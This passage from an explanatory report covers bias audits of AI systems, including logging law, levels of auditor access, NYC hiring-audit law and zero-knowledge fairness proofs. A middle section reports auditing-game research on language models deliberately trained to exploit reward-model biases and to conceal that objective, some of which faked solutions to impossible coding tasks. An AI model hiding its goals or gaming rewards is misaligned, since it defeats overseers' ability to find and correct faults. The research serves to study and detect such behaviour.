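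European law requires only part of this. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to design them to record events automatically. Makers and the companies that use the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The act does not explicitly require a hiring tool's logs to contain the full instructions or the random settings. The EU is postponing these rules to December 2027, and they do not cover an ordinary chatbot on a social network.

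Six months is also short compared with how long real disputes can last. The Austrian consumer whose credit agency claimed trade secrecy waited more than six years for a ruling, so even California's four-year rule for employers would have been too short for him. But longer storage increases the risk to privacy, because the context of an answer often includes private conversations.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models attach duties to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, which mainly suits retraining. A new system prompt takes almost no computing power, but one changed Grok's answers to political questions within days. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose any change to instructions, filters or search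 tools within a fixed period, and to retest a model if its behaviour shifts by more than a set amount.

Companies could keep such records without publishing their secrets. Replicate, one of the hosting companies in the study, labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files. If anything in the files changes, so does the hash. A chatbot's owner could publish the hash of its secret instructions on the day it adopts them and store the text privately. In a dispute years later, a judge could recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had handed over the same text.

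## What auditors find with more or less access

Good records help only if someone is allowed to inspect them. An auditor looking for bias may have access to anything from a public chat window to the developer's complete files. Researchers have measured how much access matters by planting a fault in a language model and asking others to find it. A New York City law requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools.

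### Levels of access

Besides black-box and white-box access, Casper and colleagues describe two intermediate levels and one that concerns information outside the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds to a search for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Gaps between groups, and the effect of changing a name or postcode |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Preferences too small to change the answer |
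| De facto white-box | Permission to run any test on the model's internals, but no way to copy the weights | Which internal parts carry information about race or sex, and what happens without them |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same tests, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Where the bias came from |

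Black-box tests can show that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 random questions and gets no biased answers. If 0.3% of its answers were biased, the auditor would still see none about one time in 20. In a million conversations, that rate would produce 3,000 biased answers.

White-box access can give stronger evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect examples and compare them, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the program can't, the chatbot probably doesn't distinguish between the two groups. If it can, the auditor still has to find out whether the chatbot uses the information, for example by removing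 it as Karvonen and Marks did.

Outside-the-box information can reveal that the people who labelled the training data all came from one group, or that the developer has already found a problem. The decisive fact in the hospital study, that the score predicted cost, was also outside-the-box information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box audits work on any kind of model, test its actual behavior, and carry less risk than deeper access. Google went further in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. An owner who knows how outsiders will test a system can also mislead them.

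### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model with a secret fault and gave four teams of researchers three days to find it. The fault concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favoured answers with superfluous spaces or made-up content. These biases are scoring errors rather than unfair treatment of a group, but a reward model that favoured stereotypes could shape a language model in the same way.

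The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the second step, which had appeared only in the documents. It had therefore learned a general aim, to produce whatever reward models score highly, as well as specific habits.

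Three of the teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful teams drew revealing answers from the model in conversation, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at any moment, so researchers can often tell what each one responds to.

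Access to the training data mattered a lot because the documents described the biases in plain words. A team that noticed an odd habit, or a feature that accompanied it, could search for related documents and read the explanation. Someone tracing an ordinary stereotype is unlikely to find such documents. The game also cannot show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more, because every team had both or neither.

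In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights, so that others could study it. Before they trained their model to hide its aim, its answers often revealed that aim when an automated questioner pressed it. After the training, they almost never did, even when the questioner already had that information.

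They also tried two indirect black-box methods. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other has it complete a text about an unnamed assistant's strange behaviour. These methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, in the original experiment, but almost always failed in the replication.

Looking inside the model was more promising. One feature became active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals or encouraged the user to vote. The same feature responded to the training documents about reward models, which suggests that the model had linked these seemingly unrelated habits. But the feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers did not test whether it would have helped an auditor who did not already know what to look for.

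### AI agents as auditors

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. It could chat with the original model, examine its features and search the training data by meaning. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and often stuck with its first idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The features and the data search were the key tools. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

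In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models. They taught each of 14 hidden behaviours to some models through documents describing it and to others through conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

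| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which shifts the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The most successful tool required only black-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received this stronger training. The agent found their behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over all sets of tools.

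Some tools failed because of how the agent used them. Steered models often output false confessions, and the agent wasted time on faults the models did not have. In another case, the target faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never identified the fault.

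One of the 14 behaviours resembled discrimination. The target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the target, and no white-box tool helped. When a second model helped the agent get the target to write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the target had learned the behaviour. The target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. A tester who varied only names and pronouns would have missed this behaviour.

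None of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, so the benchmark does not test the access that had helped so much in the earlier game, where only the teams with more access succeeded. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The benchmark's white-box tools were also at an early stage. Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported success rates of about 83% to 91% with improved honesty steering on the models trained on documents. The original steering tool had reached 35% to 39% on those models. The improved rates roughly match those of the best black-box tool, which had scored 87% and 83%.

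In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported a method that worked on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of the responses to suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. This selection is reasonable for testing whether the method works at all, but it leaves out subtler behaviours.

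All these success rates come from models with one known, deliberately planted fault. A fault planted by brief training on a narrow topic may leave clearer traces inside a model than a bias learned gradually from large amounts of ordinary text. When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can check what it missed, because the model's faults aren't known in advance.

### New York City's bias audits

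Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions, an employer must have an independent auditor examine it and must notify applicants (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The employer must repeat the audit every year and publish a summary. The audit covers race and sex but not age or disability, so it would not have helped with the age claim against Workday.

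The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of a group that the tool selects by the same share for the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the minimum that satisfies the federal guideline.

The ratio can look much more certain than it is. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 = 33% and their ratio would be 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60/120 = 50% and the ratio would be 1.0. The published 0.8 is therefore consistent with anything from a large gap to no gap, although neither extreme is likely.

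For tools that produce a score, the audit reports how many people in each group score above the median. But employers often interview only the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. The top 20 might still be 15 men and 5 women, and if the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio for women is 0.33.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where an audit disclosed the number of these applicants, the researchers calculated the lowest possible ratios, as in the example above, and 70% were below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% were below 0.8.

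Even a complete audit might not describe the employer that published it. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the publishing employer. Some audits used artificial test data instead of real applicants, and at least one used random numbers as the scores, so its results could not be used to assess the tool.

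### How few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking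 the law, has decided that it is exempt, or uses no such tool.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The law does not forbid using a biased tool, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue under other laws. Auditors in a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

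Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their sample. Their sample was larger and later than the earlier study's, and they counted audits rather than single ratios, so the two findings don't conflict. An audit reports ratios for many combinations of race and sex, and it counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

### The state comptroller's audit

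In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

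Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts many of these bias audits.) The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

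In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers check their existing audits in a "privileged review", which would protect the findings in the same way that Workday's bias tests are protected.

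Applicants have gained little from the law so far. None of the audits the students found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what data the tool used. An applicant may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it. Even an applicant who finds and understands an audit learns only how the tool treated groups of people, perhaps at other companies, and not her own score or the reason for it.

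Researchers and the comptroller could check the audits because the figures were published, whereas nobody outside Workday can check that company's internal tests. Gerchick and colleagues often found that a new audit had replaced the previous one at the same web address. They recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to a public archive in a standard format and keep the old versions available.

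### Inspecting a model in private

Companies can allow a thorough inspection without publishing their models. For example, a regulator can send inspectors to a company's offices to examine the weights, training data and internal records. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also see their clients' secrets, but contracts and laws forbid them to disclose or profit from what they learn. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make a leak through an auditor no more likely than one through an employee. Employees can already take secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly hire knowledgeable researchers from each other.

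Such an inspection could settle nearly every question in this report's earlier cases that can be answered from someone's records, such as how COMPAS treated sex. But everyone else has to rely on the inspectors' competence. New York's department missed most of the potential violations in public documents. If it had inspected secret models instead, the comptroller's staff would have had much more trouble finding what it missed.

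Auditors can also work in a secure computing environment, where they run tests on the company's own computers but can't copy the weights. In one proposed version, the company gives the auditors a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones. The auditors write their tests, check that they run, and send them to the company, which runs them on the real model and returns the results. Auditors could remove a race direction from a secret hiring model's activations this way and see how the interview rates change.

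When a company runs auditors' tests on its own model, it must not return enough information for them to reconstruct the weights. The products of weights and the activations that feed into them, for example, may be enough. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular tests, and someone independent has to rule on its objections so that it can't block every test that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet designed a system that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. The auditors must also trust that the company ran their tests on the model it actually uses.

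### Proving fairness without showing the model

Cryptography can partly solve this problem of trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which binds the company to particular weights without revealing them. It then publishes a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed model passes a certain fairness test.

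The invented lender from the beginning shows what such a proof could establish. When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the gap between two groups' average scores is

*w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*δ*ₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of an input and *δ*ᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for that input. Minority and majority applicants had similar incomes and debts, but 89% of the minority applicants and 18% of the majority applicants lived in North. The difference of 71 percentage points could come from a public census. The model took 14 more points from people in North, so the gap was 14 × 0.71 = 9.9 points.

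This lender could not prove that the gap is below five points, because that is false. If it reduced the postcode's effect to five points, the gap would be 5 × 0.71 ≈ 3.6 points, and the lender could prove the statement. The public would learn that the gap was under five points, but not that it was 3.6 or that the model used postcodes.

A neural network is harder to audit, because its average output can't be calculated from the averages of its inputs alone. The obvious method is to run the model on many test cases and prove each output, but this is very slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such method would take about four days (343,000 seconds) for a network with only 62,000 weights. Another system can prove one output of a language model with 13 billion weights in 15 minutes. One testing method needs 7,600 outputs, and proving them one after another at that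 speed would take 79 days.

FairZK calculates an upper limit on the gap between two groups without running the model on test cases. It uses the model's weights, the difference between the groups' average inputs, and how far individuals can be from those averages. Part of the calculation measures how much each layer can magnify a difference. If one layer can at most double it and the next can at most triple it, the two together can magnify it at most sixfold. FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

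The true gap may be much smaller than the upper limit, so a fair model can fail the test. Zhang and colleagues developed the method for relatively simple networks that give yes-or-no answers, not for chatbots. The proof applies only to a population that matches the statistics behind it, and a lender's applicants may differ from the census population.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes OATH, a system in which a company commits to a model and a dataset, then proves how the model's results differ between groups in that dataset. The proof uses individual cases instead of general statistics, but the result may not hold for applicants outside the dataset.

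The three approaches compare as follows.

| | What it can establish | Who can check it | Cost and size of model | What a refused applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by a regulator | Whatever the weights, data and records contain | The inspectors | Expert staff and time on site, for any size | Only what the regulator publishes or orders the company to tell her |
| Secure computing environment | The results of the tests the company permits | Approved auditors, if they trust the company to run the tests properly | A secure system and the computing for each test, for any size | Only what the auditors may publish |
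| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model passes one fairness test | Anyone | 343 seconds for 47 million weights | That the model passed |

The last entry helps the applicant only if the company used the committed model in her case. She needs a second proof, showing that this model produced her result. FairZK does not provide that proof, which would take about 15 minutes per applicant for a model as large as the 13-billion-weight one.

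### The missing reasons

A woman in North who receives both proofs still does not know why the lender refused her. She knows that the average gap between the groups is below five points and that the lender used the same model for her as for everyone else. She cannot tell whether her postcode or her debts led to the refusal, so she cannot correct a mistake or improve her chances. An engineer could not use the proofs to find and fix the cause of a gap either.

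A cryptographic proof can show that a model meets a standard, but people still have to choose the standard and the test for it. A test that compared average scores would have missed the bias in the hospital risk score, and in the case of COMPAS, two reasonable standards of fairness were incompatible.

One reply is that reasons without proof can be worthless, like the statement about "equal weighting" that D & B gave CK. A zero-knowledge proof would at least prevent a company from attributing its decision to a model it had not used.

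The same technique could also make the lender's reasons more reliable. If the lender tells the woman that another €3,000 of income would have got her the loan, it could run the committed model on her application with that change and prove the result without revealing any weights. This would prevent the lender from inventing a reason, but it could still choose which change to report unless a regulator chose it.

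How much the missing reasons matter depends on what someone needs to know. The applicants suing Workday mainly need to know whether the tools put older people at a disadvantage, and a proof covering the relevant groups and jobs could show that without explaining any individual rejection. Glenn Rodríguez needed to know how one wrong answer on his COMPAS form had changed his score, which a proof about group averages could not have shown.
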